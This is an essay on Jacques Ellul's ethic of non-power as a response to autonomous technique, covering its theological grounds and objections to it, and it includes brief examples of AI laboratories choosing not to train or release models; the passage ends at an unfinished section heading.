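# The ethics of non-power as a response to autonomous technique

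## The problem: technical growth that no one steers

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and lay theologian, argued that people should freely choose not to do some of what technology enables them to do. He called this non-power (in French, *non-puissance*). He offered it as a Christian answer to a problem he had first described without any appeal to religion: technical methods multiply and spread into every part of life, and nobody directs the process.

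### Ellul and the two halves of his work

Ellul grew up poor in Bordeaux, the only child of a father who was often out of work. In 1930, as a student at university there, he read Karl Marx and felt that he finally understood why his family was poor. Marx remained the main influence on his sociology even after he rejected communism. But Marx had little to tell him about death or love, and in the same years he became a Protestant. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, finds both Marx's influence and Protestant faith in nearly everything Ellul wrote afterwards.

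In 1940 France's Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany, dismissed Jacques Ellul from his teaching post. He farmed for the rest of the war and helped Jewish families and resistance fighters reach safety, often by arranging forged papers. From 1944 until 1980 he taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux. He sat on the city council for less than a year and came away convinced that a politician can do nothing against the government bureaucracy. His opinion of politicians had not improved by the time he wrote about technology.

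Ellul's books fall into two groups, and Rognon (2024), in *Theology of Technique*, counts about thirty in each. The first group is sociological. These books study politics, propaganda, art, revolution and the technology that underlies them all, and they never mention the Bible or Ellul's faith. The best known is *The Technological Society*, which he finished in 1949 and published in French in 1954, with an English translation in 1964. The second group covers theology, biblical commentary and Christian ethics. Ellul wanted readers to keep both groups in mind, and Rognon pairs their volumes, treating *The Ethics of Freedom* as a response to *The Technological Society* and *Hope in Time of Abandonment* as a response to *The Technological System*. Ellul took the model from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who left opposed positions in tension rather than look for a higher view that would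 reconcile them.

This explains why the sociological books end without a remedy. "I describe a world without exit," Ellul told an interviewer, "with the conviction that God accompanies man". The sociological books cover only the first part of that sentence. A late book, *Theology and Technique*, covers both parts and contains his longest treatment of non-power. Ellul completed it but never managed to publish it. It came out in French in 2014 and in English in 2024, with the subtitle *Toward an Ethic of Non-Power*.

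### Technique and its autonomy

Ellul studied what he called technique, which he insisted was not the same as technology. He defined it as the whole body of methods, in any field, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency". Machines are only one part of it. Bureaucracy is another, and Elwell's *Technique and Control* (2026) adds counselling, sport, advertising and parenting to the fields where Ellul saw it. In each of them, people have replaced a habit or tradition with a deliberate procedure, chosen because it works best.

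Jacques Ellul ascribed seven characteristics to technique, and his argument that no one steers it rests on two of them, self-augmentation and autonomy. He used "self-augmentation" to mean that technical advances build on one another at a growing rate, while the number of technicians also grows, and that this continues without decisive human intervention. He used "autonomy" to mean that technique develops by its own logic, and that morality, politics and economics do not decide its course.

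Matlack's example of standardised testing in American schools shows both, though it involves hardly any machinery. Suppose a school authority adopts a common test to find out how much its pupils are learning. Scores make pupils and schools comparable, so teachers look for methods that raise scores, and people lose sight of what education is for, although nobody has decided to drop the question. Publishers write the test, other firms build the technology that marks it, statisticians analyse the results, and officials and legislators decide what should follow from them. All these people now have a professional interest in better tests, and better tests create more work of the same kind. Each step is a sensible response to the one before, yet a teacher or parent who dislikes the result will find that nobody chose it and that no particular person could reverse it.

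This example illustrates self-augmentation. As Rognon describes it, the earlier technique makes the later one necessary, and the process as a whole has causes but no longer any goal. Problems drive this growth as well as successes. Elwell cites the car, which brought congestion, pollution and urban sprawl. People have responded with further techniques, which have effects of their own.

Autonomy is the stronger claim that once a more efficient method is possible, people adopt it because it is possible, and the economic, political or moral reasons they give come afterwards. Ellul sometimes wrote about technique as if it had a will, and in one passage he compared it to an organism, but the claim does not depend on such figurative language. His own example was automation. He held that industry and the armed forces adopted it because they could, although they appeared to do so for economic and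 military reasons.

He accepted that people control particular techniques. They operate machines, build roads and print newspapers on purpose. But he thought the whole to which these techniques belong had escaped control. Since the book appeared, critics have disputed whether any such whole exists.

### Gabor's law

A popular saying expresses the same outlook. Rognon quotes it as "Whatever can be technically realized will be realized" and attributes it to Dennis Gabor (1900–1979), the Hungarian-born physicist who won the 1971 Nobel Prize for inventing holography. Taken as a prediction, Gabor's law is bolder than the theory of autonomy, which describes how technique develops as a whole. The law covers every technical possibility, so it would be refuted by one thing that people could do but never did.

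In Rognon's account, however, the law matters to an Ellulian ethics more as an article of faith than as a prediction. Ellul thought that technical progress had done more than anything else to strip the world of the sacred, but that people cannot stop believing in something and so came to revere technique itself. "It is not technique which subjugates us," he wrote in *The New Demons*, "but the sacred transferred onto technique." In his view, people regard technique with fascination and fear, give up other goods for it, including their relationships and spiritual life, and hear criticism of it as a kind of sacrilege.

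On this reading, Gabor's law is the creed of that religion, and people obey it. An engineer who is certain that somebody will build a device sees little point in refusing to build it herself. If she builds it, she adds another instance of the law. Belief in the law therefore produces some of the evidence for it, which is a good reason not to take that evidence at face value.

Ellul called the cure profanation, by which he meant stripping technique of its sacred status so that it becomes a mere means again. He was not asking anyone to live without techniques. A person can keep using a method but stop believing that its use, or its next improvement, is inevitable.

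### Three answers that Ellul rejects

Most people who worry about technology propose to use it well, direct it towards worthy goals, or help people keep up with it, rather than refuse any of it. Ellul examined these answers in his 1983 essay "The Search for Ethics in a Technicist Society". In its opening paragraphs (Ellul 1983, in *Ellul and Technique*), he repeats that technique is neither a machine nor a collection of machines, methods and products. It was once a secondary factor in an otherwise non-technical society, but it no longer is. He concludes that if technique is a milieu and a system, the moral problem concerns the whole of it, and "particular choices no longer have much significance" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics*).

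He thinks this already rules out the first answer, that people should put technique to good use. That answer assumes that each technique is a neutral tool and that only its use matters. But using one technique rightly does not change the system. A considerate driver, for example, still lives in a city that planners laid out for cars.

The second answer is that people should impose ends on technique. This sounds more ambitious, because it concerns the direction of research and development as well as the behaviour of users. Ellul replies by distinguishing three kinds of ends: ideals, such as justice or freedom; goals, such as those of a nation; and objectives, such as the particular problem a researcher is trying to solve this year. He says that science and technique develop according to objectives, only rarely and by accident in relation to goals, and never for the sake of ideals. Although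 a government may proclaim that its science serves freedom, the researcher still works on the next unsolved problem. Theologians and philosophers, who deal with values, have no influence on the specialists and cannot require them to abandon a line of research for the sake of a value.

Both answers would put human beings in charge, but Ellul complains that neither specifies which ones. In his view, most politicians cannot grasp technique. A specialist understands only a tiny portion of it, and an ordinary citizen uses only a tiny piece of the apparatus, so he doubts that either could modify the whole. Social classes and other collectivities, if they exist as definite entities at all, know nothing of technique as a system. Councils of wise people have often served mainly to display their own importance, and he thinks no better of international commissions and treaties. He concludes that "no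 one knows" who should set the ends or take hold of the apparatus.

This part of the essay poses its strongest challenge to practical proposals, because anyone who calls for control of technology can answer it only by saying who would be in control. But it does not prove that specialists who each see only a fragment must be blind as a group, since large organisations pool partial knowledge every day.

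A further argument partly closes the gap. Even if a competent body existed, technique would already have formed its members. They were born into a world where it was a given, learned as children to cross the street at traffic lights, and went through schooling that prepared them for technical employment. Consumption, work, news, television and games (Ellul was already writing about computer games in 1983) have gone on shaping them since. Ellul says that these people, fitted to technique in advance, are supposed to master it and turn it in another direction, and that they obviously cannot do so with any independence. Pooling their knowledge does not help. A committee can correct one member's ignorance with another's expertise, but if all its members learned from the same surroundings what counts as a good result, none of them can correct that shared standard.

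The third answer gives up the hope of control and asks people to adapt. In Ellul's somewhat sarcastic account, technique is the ultimate fact, and sensible people adjust to facts. On this view, feelings, principles and beliefs left over from older ways of life keep technique from working better, so the ethical course is to remove them and fit humanity perfectly to its new conditions. "Adaptation becomes a moral criterion," he writes. This answer makes technique the standard for judging people and their ethics, when an ethics is supposed to supply a standard for judging technique.

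Ellul's earlier work gives more concrete reasons. He thought that people were adapting all the time, but he worried about what adapting did to them. According to Elwell, Ellul thought that many workers who say they are satisfied with monotonous jobs had adapted by going numb and had stopped taking any initiative or responsibility. At the end of *The Technological Society*, Ellul discussed scientists' forecasts for the year 2000 and asked how a society could ever arrive at the life they described. He thought that only a totalitarian dictatorship could change people that much.

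All three answers assume that technical growth will continue. The first two require finding somebody to put in charge of it, and the third requires people to keep pace. The remaining option is refusal, which means not doing something that one could do. Refusal does not require anyone to control the whole apparatus. Ellul thought no one could steer it because each person handles only a tiny piece, but a person can still stop handling that piece. People may not be free enough to do even this, since those who refuse grew up in the same surroundings as those who would take charge, and Ellul himself had written that particular choices count for little.

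## What counts as non-power

Ellul used three terms to distinguish refusal from inability. Power (*puissance* in French) is the capacity to do something, powerlessness (*impuissance*) is the lack of that capacity, and non-power is having the capacity and choosing not to use it. People who leave something undone because they are unable to do it, or who would do it if they were allowed to, have not refused it. According to Rognon, Ellul coined "non-power" on the model of "non-violence".

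The definition requires that the agent can do the thing and freely declines to do it. Someone who practises non-power may still do most of what she can do. Rognon's shorter version, "refusing to do everything that we can do", could be read as doing nothing at all, but Ellul meant doing less than everything. Coccimiglio (2021), in *Verso un'ecologia del tecnologico*, quotes a 1980 essay in which Ellul says that the heart of the matter is people's willingness not to do all that they are capable of.

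The English word "power" can also mislead. *Puissance* suggests might or capability, but "power" also means authority over others, so a reader who knows of Ellul's anarchist sympathies may take non-power for a theory of government. Coccimiglio finds a similar double meaning in Italian. She grants that the anarchist reading has some use, but thinks Ellul was proposing an ethic of limits, not calling for a society without a state or hierarchy.

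### Ability and free choice

Ellul drew on a distinction between thresholds and limits made by Ivan Illich (1926–2002), an Austrian-born critic of industrial society who called Ellul his master. Necessity imposes a threshold, which people must respect to survive. A limit is a line that a group draws for itself between what it will and will not do. A fishing village that stops fishing because the fish have gone has reached a threshold. It practises non-power only when it sets a limit, such as leaving half of a healthy stock in the sea.

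A modern agent's ability depends largely on equipment. According to Coccimiglio, Ellul held that power today exists only as a result of means. Someone who wants to do something but lacks the means therefore has no power to renounce. This makes ability fairly easy to check, since an outsider can often find out whether a firm owns the machines it promises not to switch on.

Free choice is harder to check. A person who yields to a threat has not freely declined, but a person who declines because it suits her meets both conditions. Suppose a firm could launch a product but drops it because it would lose money. The firm had the capacity and nobody forced it, yet it made the same calculation of results that would have led it to launch a profitable product. In a passage from *The Subversion of Christianity* (1984) that Rognon quotes, Ellul sets a stricter standard. He describes a love, a gift and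 a service "for nothing", and he excludes even sacrifice for a cause that one would like to see win, so the firm's decision would not count as non-power.

Ellul probably used "for nothing" to mean that the refuser does not make her refusal depend on whether it brings any benefit. He can hardly have meant "for no reason", because in 1980 he gave a reason for holding back when he told people to do so if they could not foresee an action's wider and long-term effects. Refusing regardless of benefit is a stricter standard than the two conditions. Few actual refusals would meet it, so it is worth keeping separate.

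### How the idea developed

Ellul began calling for non-power late in his career. Ferraz (2024), in *A Ética do não-poder de Jacques Ellul*, finds no explicit call to it before the article "Technology and the Gospel", published in 1977, the year Ellul turned sixty-five. By then he had already written against violence and for limits to technique.

In 1980 Ellul published short essays in two American collections under nearly the same title, "The Ethics of Nonpower" and "The Power of Technique and the Ethics of Non-Power". In Coccimiglio's account, they explain why Ellul saw a danger in the growth of power itself as well as in its misuse. Ellul argues that every increase in power ends up weakening values, but people need shared values to set limits and respect them. As those values weaken, people lose the ability to judge their own actions, and the only rule left to them is that whatever can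 be done must be done, which turns Gabor's law from a forecast into an order. In his writings on non-power, Ellul also warns that people who recognise no limit can easily justify torture or the concentration camp.

This is too sweeping as history. Surgeons who learned to transplant organs, for instance, also had to work out rules about consent and about when a donor counts as dead. New power sometimes leads people to set limits they had no reason to set before. But the case for non-power requires only the weaker claim that power does not come with limits, so somebody has to choose them. In "The Ethics of Nonpower", Ellul describes non-power as a permanent decision that institutions must make as well as individuals, and he wants a way of teaching that does without competition.

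For a short time Ellul gave the idea a political programme. In *Changer de révolution* (1982) he linked non-power with giving up the centralised state and military means, shortening working hours, and ending wage labour. He hoped people could use the helpful possibilities of modern techniques for human liberation. By *The Technological Bluff* (1988), as Coccimiglio relates, he had decided this hope was vain. The programme is therefore a poor guide to his settled view, although he kept the ethic itself.

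Ellul's 1983 essay "The Search for Ethics in a Technicist Society" rejected the three usual answers to technique and set out what his own ethic would contain. *The Subversion of Christianity* then contrasted non-power with non-violence, and *What I Believe* (1987) made the boldest claim for it, that "only non-power has a chance to save the world". In 1991 Ellul published *Si tu es le Fils de Dieu*, a study of the sufferings and temptations of Jesus. Ferraz quotes its definition of non-power as a decision, by someone who holds a power, not to use it, even to defend his own life. Including one's own life makes the demand more severe, but the two conditions, holding a power and deciding not to use it, are the same as in 1980.

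The posthumous book is the hardest of these texts to date. Rognon says Ellul completed it, but the catalogue description of Ellul's *Theology and Technique* (2024) calls it incomplete. Ellul drafted it in the 1970s. A team that included three of his children and a grandson later assembled the volume from his outline, combining unpublished essays and notes with pieces he had already published and approved for the book. The French edition of 2014 includes the 1983 essay, so any given page may not date from the original draft. In his introduction to Ellul's *Les sources de l'éthique chrétienne* (2018), Rognon values the posthumous book for its concrete proposals for applying the ethic, which he finds too rare in Ellul's work.

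### Why non-violence is not enough

Ellul opposed violence and was close to the non-violent movements of his time, but he thought non-violence covered too little. A company can do everything in its power to ruin its competitors without physically hurting anyone. According to Ferraz, violence is one part of the technical system, while the spirit of power runs through all of it. Rognon pictures the two ideas as concentric circles, with non-violence inside non-power. His examples of non-power that goes beyond non-violence are a driver who limits her speed, an employee who refuses to compete for advancement, and a parent who brings up children to cooperate.

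Ellul's second complaint was about the reasons people give for non-violence. He wrote that it "generally has an objective: non-power, period". Suppose a movement adopts non-violence to win a political struggle. When critics doubt the method, its leaders point to Gandhi and reply that it works. In Ellul's view, they have then accepted the standard of technique, by which a method that does not succeed has no value. Non-violence has become another technique, even if a soft one. Members who chose it because it works have no reason to keep to it once violence seems more likely to work. Ellul thought this was why non-violent groups so often end up with a violent wing that overtakes them.

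Ellul's argument applies to people whose commitment to non-violence depends on results. It does not apply to someone who would stay non-violent in defeat, even if she hopes or predicts that she will win. Gandhi treated non-violence as a religious duty as well as a way of resisting British rule. An activist may also mention its successes because her listeners care about success. Ellul's argument is better described as a criticism of one way of justifying non-violence than of non-violence itself, and people could justify non-power in the same way. A company, for example, could adopt it as a marketing strategy. In an interview that Ferraz cites, Ellul said that he favoured non-power by spiritual conviction and that it was certainly not an effective technique, but other people could still try to make it one.

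Rognon quotes Ellul as saying that the choice of non-power "does not exclude an accidental act of violence", which is puzzling if non-power includes non-violence. Rognon does not explain the word "accidental", but Ellul's wider view of violence suggests a meaning. Coccimiglio reports that Ellul placed violence in the realm of necessity, never in that of freedom, and rejected any division between violence that liberates and violence that enslaves. On that view, a person committed to non-power might strike somebody under pressure. This lapse does not end her commitment, but she cannot plan for it or afterwards call it an exercise of her freedom.

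Ellul's wartime help to Jewish families and resistance fighters only partly fits this remark. He committed no violence himself, though some of the people he helped were fighting. His help was deliberate and illegal, and it took skill. He could have stayed on his farm and done nothing, so the example shows that non-power has little to do with staying uninvolved. His comments on self-defence concern a person's own life and leave open how far she may use her abilities to protect someone else's. Rognon summarises the ethic as choosing the possibilities that serve life and love over those that serve power for its own sake.

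### Non-power, freedom, conflict and transgression

The 1983 essay gives the new ethic four features: non-power, freedom, conflict and transgression. Non-power and freedom correspond roughly to the two conditions of the definition. Conflict and transgression describe what happens when someone acts on them in a technical society.

A person shows that she is free of her means when she leaves some of them unused. If she always does whatever they allow, her means determine what she does. Ellul thought it the great lie of modern society that one can be powerful and free at once. He did not equate freedom with having as many options as possible, and he called the freedom of economic liberalism a pretext because it allows the strong to crush everyone else. He also did not believe that people long to be free. In *The Ethics of Freedom* he says that their needs for security, conformity and an easy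 life are deeper and more constant, and that they will give up freedom to satisfy them. They do resent harsh rulers, but he thought this was because they would like to give the orders themselves.

Conflict comes next because the other two bring it about. Coccimiglio quotes, in French, the essay's statement that the ethic of non-power and freedom creates tensions and conflicts. Technique pushes people towards uniformity, so anyone who declines a standard method gets in the way of those who rely on it. Ellul welcomed this. Coccimiglio takes him to mean controlled and negotiated conflict, which stops a group from closing in on itself without destroying it. The group can then change by its own efforts again, without waiting for the next technique to change it. For example, a nurse who will not use the hospital's new scheduling software makes her colleagues discuss what the software is for.

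The refuser transgresses by limiting her own actions, because this breaks the command to do everything that can be done. Transgression can therefore belong to an ethic of limits, even though to transgress is to step over a limit. For people who hold technique sacred, her refusal is a real offence, and Ellul elsewhere calls it profanation. He says in one of the 1980 essays that people must destroy the illusion of progress in particular. So a refusal can satisfy both conditions and still transgress nothing. For example, a man who has never owned a television because he has never thought about it offends against no belief, his own or his neighbours'.

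### Five cases

The two conditions, with the stricter standard of motive held in reserve, are enough to sort most examples.

A state that disarms because it has lost a war is powerless rather than practising non-power. It did not give up its weapons freely, and once the victors have taken them, it has none left to renounce. This is true even if its government sincerely praises peace. If, a generation later, the country has the factories and money to rearm, its former enemies no longer object, and it still chooses not to, it meets both conditions for non-power, although its army may be the same size as before.

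An AI laboratory that lacks the chips for a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, is in a similar position. The largest runs need very many specialised chips. A laboratory that neither has nor can rent them cannot do the run, so an announcement that it will not do so is empty, or at best a promise about the future. A possible exception is a laboratory that could have bought the chips last year and chose not to. It practised non-power then, and its present inability is the result.

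A driver who keeps well below her car's top speed practises non-power on a small scale. She could go faster, and she chooses not to each time she drives. She makes that choice freely when the law and the traffic would let her speed up, whereas if she stays at the legal limit because she has seen a police car, she is mostly obeying. If she holds back to save fuel, she still meets the two conditions, but Ellul's stricter standard would exclude her because she has made the decision for efficiency.

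A second laboratory has the chips for a training run but declines it permanently. This case fits the definition better than any other on the list because the laboratory can act, has decided not to, and does not plan to reverse the decision when circumstances improve. That matches Ellul's description of non-power as permanent and institutional. The laboratory's reasons still matter. The refusal is barely free if a regulator was about to forbid the run, and if the directors expected a loss, it is free but calculated. An outsider would learn most from whether the laboratory still refused once the run was both legal and profitable.

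The difficult case is a laboratory that delays releasing its model until the model passes certain tests. During the delay it meets both conditions, since it could release the model today and chooses not to. But if the staff expect the model to pass and will repair it until it does, the tests are just a stage in making the product. The laboratory is only postponing the release and will end up doing everything it is able to do. This conditional restraint may be prudent, but it is not non-power. If failing the tests would really mean never releasing the model, the laboratory has a better claim, based on Ellul's advice to hold back when effects are uncertain. Even then, Ellul was asking about the wider and long-term effects of an action, and a test before release can settle only some of those.

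## The Christian grounds, and whether the ethic needs them

Ellul took his model of non-power from Jesus. Goddard, in *Jacques Ellul's Theological Writings*, says that the ethic comes from Ellul's understanding of Christ, and points to Ellul's late study of the temptations, *Si tu es le Fils de Dieu*. The argument is that Jesus had power and declined to use it, so people who believe in him should follow his example. Modern society has also made technique sacred, and because Christians may worship only God, they must refuse to worship technique. The example of Jesus is a reason for non-power in general, and the claim about worship explains why a Christian should practise it towards technique in particular.

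### What Jesus declined to do

In Matthew's Gospel the pattern of non-power starts when Jesus asks John the Baptist to baptise him. John objects that Jesus ought to be baptising him, but Jesus insists. He then fasts for forty days in the desert, where the devil proposes that he turn stones into bread, throw himself from the top of the Temple so that angels will catch him, and accept all the kingdoms of the world in return for worship. Jesus refuses each time, although he is hungry and the bread would harm nobody.

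When armed men come to arrest Jesus, one of his companions draws a sword. Jesus tells him to put it away, and says he could ask his Father for more than twelve legions of angels and would get them at once (Matthew 26:53). This verse supports Ellul's case more than any other, because Jesus claims the power but declines to use it. When he is on the cross, passers-by tell him to come down if he is the Son of God. The devil had used the same phrase, and Ellul took it for the title of his book. The priests say that Jesus saved others but cannot save himself. On Ellul's reading, they have mistaken non-power for powerlessness, which is easy to do because the two look the same to an onlooker.

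Theologians call the idea behind these scenes kenosis, from the Greek for emptying. In Philippians 2, Paul writes that Christ did not cling to equality with God but emptied himself, took the form of a slave and accepted death on a cross. Interpreters disagree about what he gave up. Gottfried Thomasius, a nineteenth-century German Lutheran, held that the Son gave up omnipotence and omniscience when he became human. On that view, Christ could not have come down from the cross, and his non-power lay in the earlier decision to give up those powers. Other scholars translate a rare word in the passage, *harpagmos*, as something to exploit. On their reading, Christ kept his equality with God but declined to exploit it, which is almost exactly Ellul's definition of non-power. Rognon describes the Jesus of Ellul's argument as all-powerful God, so the argument depends on a Christ who kept his power,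 and the verse about the legions supports that reading.

The episodes fit less well with Ellul's demand that non-power be "for nothing". In the next verse of Matthew, Jesus explains that if he called the angels, the scriptures would go unfulfilled. Paul adds that God exalted Christ because he humbled himself, and most Christians believe that the crucifixion achieved more than any other event in history. Ellul could reply that Jesus did not bargain over the result, since on the night of his arrest he asked his Father to spare him and then accepted his Father's will. But he was obeying, and obedience is a reason for acting. A Christian who refuses a power because God asks her to also has a reason, so she is not acting for nothing in the plainest sense, though she may well be acting without regard to what she gains.

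### From his example to a Christian's conduct

In the passage about kenosis, Paul tells his readers to have the same mind as Christ, so he is already asking them to imitate Christ. Ellul paraphrases the verses just before that passage when he describes non-power in *The Subversion of Christianity*, telling people to consider others greater than themselves and to seek their good. Rognon adds that Ellul saw Jesus, in all these episodes, practising what he had preached in the Sermon on the Mount: "Love your enemies".

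Ordinary believers cannot refuse to call on legions of angels, as Jesus did, because they have none to call, and a first-century fisherman had few powers of any kind to decline. Rognon answers that technique has changed this. People can now do by technical means what Jesus did by miracles, he argues, and transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, promise victory over death within thirty years. Whatever one thinks of that promise, the comparison makes the Gospel scenes applicable to ordinary people in a way they were not when most people could do very little.

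The rest of the argument concerns worship. According to Rognon, Ellul thought technique had enabled people to do without God, and concluded that Christians should make profaning it a priority. Rognon (2017), in *Le post-humain*, gives the examples of the car, the computer and the nuclear power station, which he says a Christian should use if they are useful and leave alone if they are useless or harmful.

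Profanation does not by itself require non-power, because someone could stop revering technique and still use all of it. Ellul's view that people show their freedom by leaving some of their means unused connects the two. If a man says his phone is only a tool but has never left it at home, he may be right, but neither he nor anyone else has much evidence for it.

"Duty" is also a slightly misleading word for what Ellul asked of Christians. He held that there is no Christian morality in the sense of a set of rules and prohibitions. He even read the Ten Commandments as promises, since the Hebrew verb form can express a future as well as an order. On this reading, God tells people that if they have no other gods, he will keep them from situations where they would kill, steal or lie. Refusing to worship technique is then part of living with God, and the particular refusals follow from that relationship,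 so nobody can list them in advance.

### Freedom and hope

Ellul's sociology portrays people so thoroughly formed by technique that they may be unable to refuse it. His theology contains an answer to this difficulty. *Activist and Ethicist, Meet Jacques Ellul*, Christianity Today's review of *The Ethics of Freedom*, describes how the book begins with people in bondage to the forces that condition them, and how God then breaks that power through Christ. Rognon calls this freedom liberation in Christ, in which God gives people some distance from themselves and from the hold that technical thinking has on their imagination. God can do this because he is "Wholly Other" and therefore outside the technical system, unlike a committee of experts, and yet came close to people by becoming human.

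This liberation is never complete, and it frees people mainly from themselves. Ellul thought every other kind of liberation only exchanged one slavery for another, whether to impulse, ideology or social conditioning. But when he became convinced at seventeen that God was present beside him, he feared losing his freedom and tried to escape by reading as many anti-Christian books as he could.

According to Christianity Today's reviewer, Ellul saw freedom as God's gift in response to hope. He distinguished between the two French words for hope. *Espoir* is the expectation that things will turn out well, as far as people can judge. *Espérance* begins where people have no grounds left for *espoir*. A woman who campaigns against a dam because she thinks the petition will stop it has *espoir*, and she will probably give up if the petition fails. If she is sure the dam will go ahead but carries on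 because she trusts that God has not abandoned the valley or its people, she has *espérance*.

As part of this hope, Ellul believed in the resurrection and came to believe that God will save the whole earth and everything in it. Ingrand, in *Bernard Charbonneau et Jacques Ellul, une pensée commune*, traces the latter belief to Ellul's study of the city in the Bible, which begins in the garden of Genesis and ends in the New Jerusalem of Revelation. In that study, as Goddard summarises it, people build cities in rebellion against God, and God finally adopts their work and puts it at the heart of the new creation. So Ellul's hostility to the worship of technique does not imply contempt for its products. Ingrand says that *espérance* takes the form of prayer, which includes protest at God's silence, as when Jesus cried out on the cross that God had forsaken him.

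### Power that could protect or heal

Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971), an American Protestant theologian and former pacifist, thought that Christians who renounce power leave other people to suffer for it. He argued this in his essay "Why the Christian Church Is Not Pacifist", published in 1940 while Germany was conquering Europe. Niebuhr agreed that Jesus taught people not to resist evil. But he thought that nations pursue their interests by force, that only opposing force restrains them, and that anyone who will never use force has in effect preferred tyranny to war. Suppose a militia is approaching a village and one villager owns a rifle. If she keeps to her principles by leaving it locked away, her neighbours suffer the consequences.

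Niebuhr's view of Jesus was close to Ellul's. In *The Nature and Destiny of Man* he wrote that divine goodness can appear in history only as a consistent refusal to use power in its rivalries, and neither man thought Jesus had taught a political strategy. They disagreed about what Christians should do. Niebuhr wanted them to take up power for justice, knowing that they would do some wrong and need forgiveness. Ellul was much more suspicious of people who do so. Hanks (2010), in *The Politics of God and the Politics of Ellul*, quotes Ellul's definition of politics as a means of conquering others and exercising power over them. Ellul connected it with a passage in Matthew 20, in which a mother asks Jesus to give her two sons the best places in his kingdom, and Jesus replies that rulers lord it over their subjects but his disciples must serve. If Ellul is right about politics, a person who seeks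 power to protect victims will probably end up protecting her own position. But he did not tell Christians to leave public life. Hanks reports that Ellul thought the small, technical tasks of politics deserved careful attention, even though they achieve little.

This reply only partly succeeds. Ellul used forged papers to protect people without force, but some victims need a protector who is stronger than their attacker. Ellul allowed that a Christian might be driven to violence, but that possibility does not give these victims a protector they can count on.

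The Gospels do not settle the matter in his favour either. In the episodes he uses, Jesus declines to rescue only himself, and in John's account of the arrest Jesus asks the soldiers to let his companions go. His example might forbid a Christian to save her own life by force, but it does not obviously forbid her to save her neighbour's. The devil's offer of the kingdoms is a harder case, because a good ruler of all of them could have protected a great many people. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), the Grand Inquisitor reproaches Christ for refusing it. But the offer required Jesus to worship the devil, and we cannot tell from the story whether he would have refused the same power without that condition.

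The miracles raise a related problem, since Jesus often used power. He healed the sick, fed crowds, calmed a storm and raised the dead. Someone following this side of his example might become a surgeon or work on vaccines, and would want more technical power to do so.

Ellul answered that a Christian has to discern which powers to use. In Rognon's summary, Jesus refused miracles that would only have displayed his omnipotence and performed those that served life and love. The Gospels support this fairly well. Jesus would not make bread for himself, but he made it for a hungry crowd. He refused critics who asked for a sign, and he often told people he had healed to keep quiet about it. In Luke's account of the arrest, he heals the man his companion wounded with a sword but does nothing to prevent his own capture.

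So the miracles do not refute the ethic, but they make it depend heavily on discernment, because the same power can serve both love and power for its own sake. A hospital may buy a scanner both to find tumours earlier and to outdo a rival. Ellul thought that Christians discern God's will with the help of the Holy Spirit, and that it is not the same for everyone. Two Christians may act in opposite ways and both be right, so neither may judge the other. This keeps the ethic from becoming a set of rules, but it also means that an outsider cannot tell whether someone has discerned well or has found a pious reason for doing what she wanted. Ellul planned a volume on the ethics of love, in which he might have said more, but he never wrote it.

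### Self-emptying for people who have little power

Daphne Hampson, a British theologian who left Christianity, objected to kenosis, or self-emptying, for a different reason. In *Theology and Feminism* (1990) she suggested that men had made it an ideal because domination was a male problem, and that it might do men good. She found it far from helpful for women, who had long been told to put themselves last. She had earlier made a similar complaint about Niebuhr, who treated pride as the basic human sin. A person who has hardly been allowed a self may need some pride, and telling her to give herself up will only harm her.

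Ellul's definition provides part of an answer, because it applies only to people who have some power. But few people are entirely powerless. A wife whose husband beats her may be able to leave, call the police or fight back, so the definition does not exempt her. Ellul extended non-power even to the defence of one's own life, and if she heard that from a pulpit, she might well conclude that God wants her to stay.

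Sarah Coakley, an Anglican priest and theologian, replied to Hampson in "Kenōsis and Subversion" (1996). She pointed out that theologians have meant very different things by kenosis, and that Hampson's criticism does not apply to all of them. Christ may have chosen never to have certain worldly forms of power, the bullying kinds that people wrongly imagine God to have, rather than giving up divine powers he once held. Coakley thought that Christians share in this chiefly through silent prayer, in which they stop trying to control things and make room for God. A woman who prays like this yields only to God. Coakley denied that this invites battering, and thought that such prayer enlarges the self and gives people the strength to speak against injustice. She also thought that feminists who rejected every form of vulnerability had accepted the assumption that power means control.

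Coakley's reply successfully defends kenosis by separating yielding to God from yielding to other people. It helps Ellul less, because he wanted people to hold back in how they treat one another and use their machines, as well as in prayer. Her version of kenosis suggests a restriction he could have accepted, that people should renounce power over others before they renounce the power to protect themselves. The abused wife could then leave without violating the ethic. But this restriction departs from Ellul's wording and from the example of Jesus, who let himself be arrested.

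### Papal teaching on technological power

Recent popes have described the problem in terms that Ellul would have recognised. In *Laudato Si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment, Pope Francis wrote that humanity had never had such power over itself and that nothing ensured it would use that power wisely. He criticised a "technocratic paradigm", in which people treat everything as material to control and accept every technical advance with profit in mind. He drew on the German priest Romano Guardini, who had argued that modern people have not learned to use power well. Francis also observed that it has become countercultural to choose a way of life even partly independent of technology. In *Laudate Deum* (2023), he applied the analysis to artificial intelligence, denied that every increase in power is progress, and called on people to rethink the meaning and limits of human power. Ferraz's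 doctoral thesis puts Ellul's non-power into dialogue with the two documents.

*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo, who succeeded Francis in 2025, signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. In the text, according to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, Leo denounces the "culture of power" driving the AI race and declares it impermissible to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI systems. When he presented the encyclical, he said that AI must be disarmed and "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

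That last phrase is close to profanation, because Leo was asking people to stop using AI for domination but left them free to use it for other purposes. The ban on lethal decisions is a limit in Illich's sense.

The popes nevertheless expect much more from governments than Ellul did. Francis wrote that people are free to limit technology and direct it toward a better kind of progress, and he wanted stronger international institutions to ensure that this happens. Leo has called for robust regulation. Ellul had rejected this answer because it does not specify who would be in control. The popes can reply that states have sometimes agreed to give up weapons they could have built. A person who obeys such an agreement because the law compels her is not practising non-power, but her motive may not matter to the people she would have harmed.

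Catholics and Protestants also tend to differ over whom Christian ethics can address. Francis addressed *Laudato Si'* to everyone, and Catholic moral teaching has traditionally held that people can know a good deal about right and wrong by reason, whatever their religion. Ellul, who followed the Swiss Protestant Karl Barth in much of his theology, took Christian ethics to begin from biblical revelation. If he was right, it is less clear what non-power offers people who do not accept that revelation.

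### Whether an unbeliever can hold the ethic

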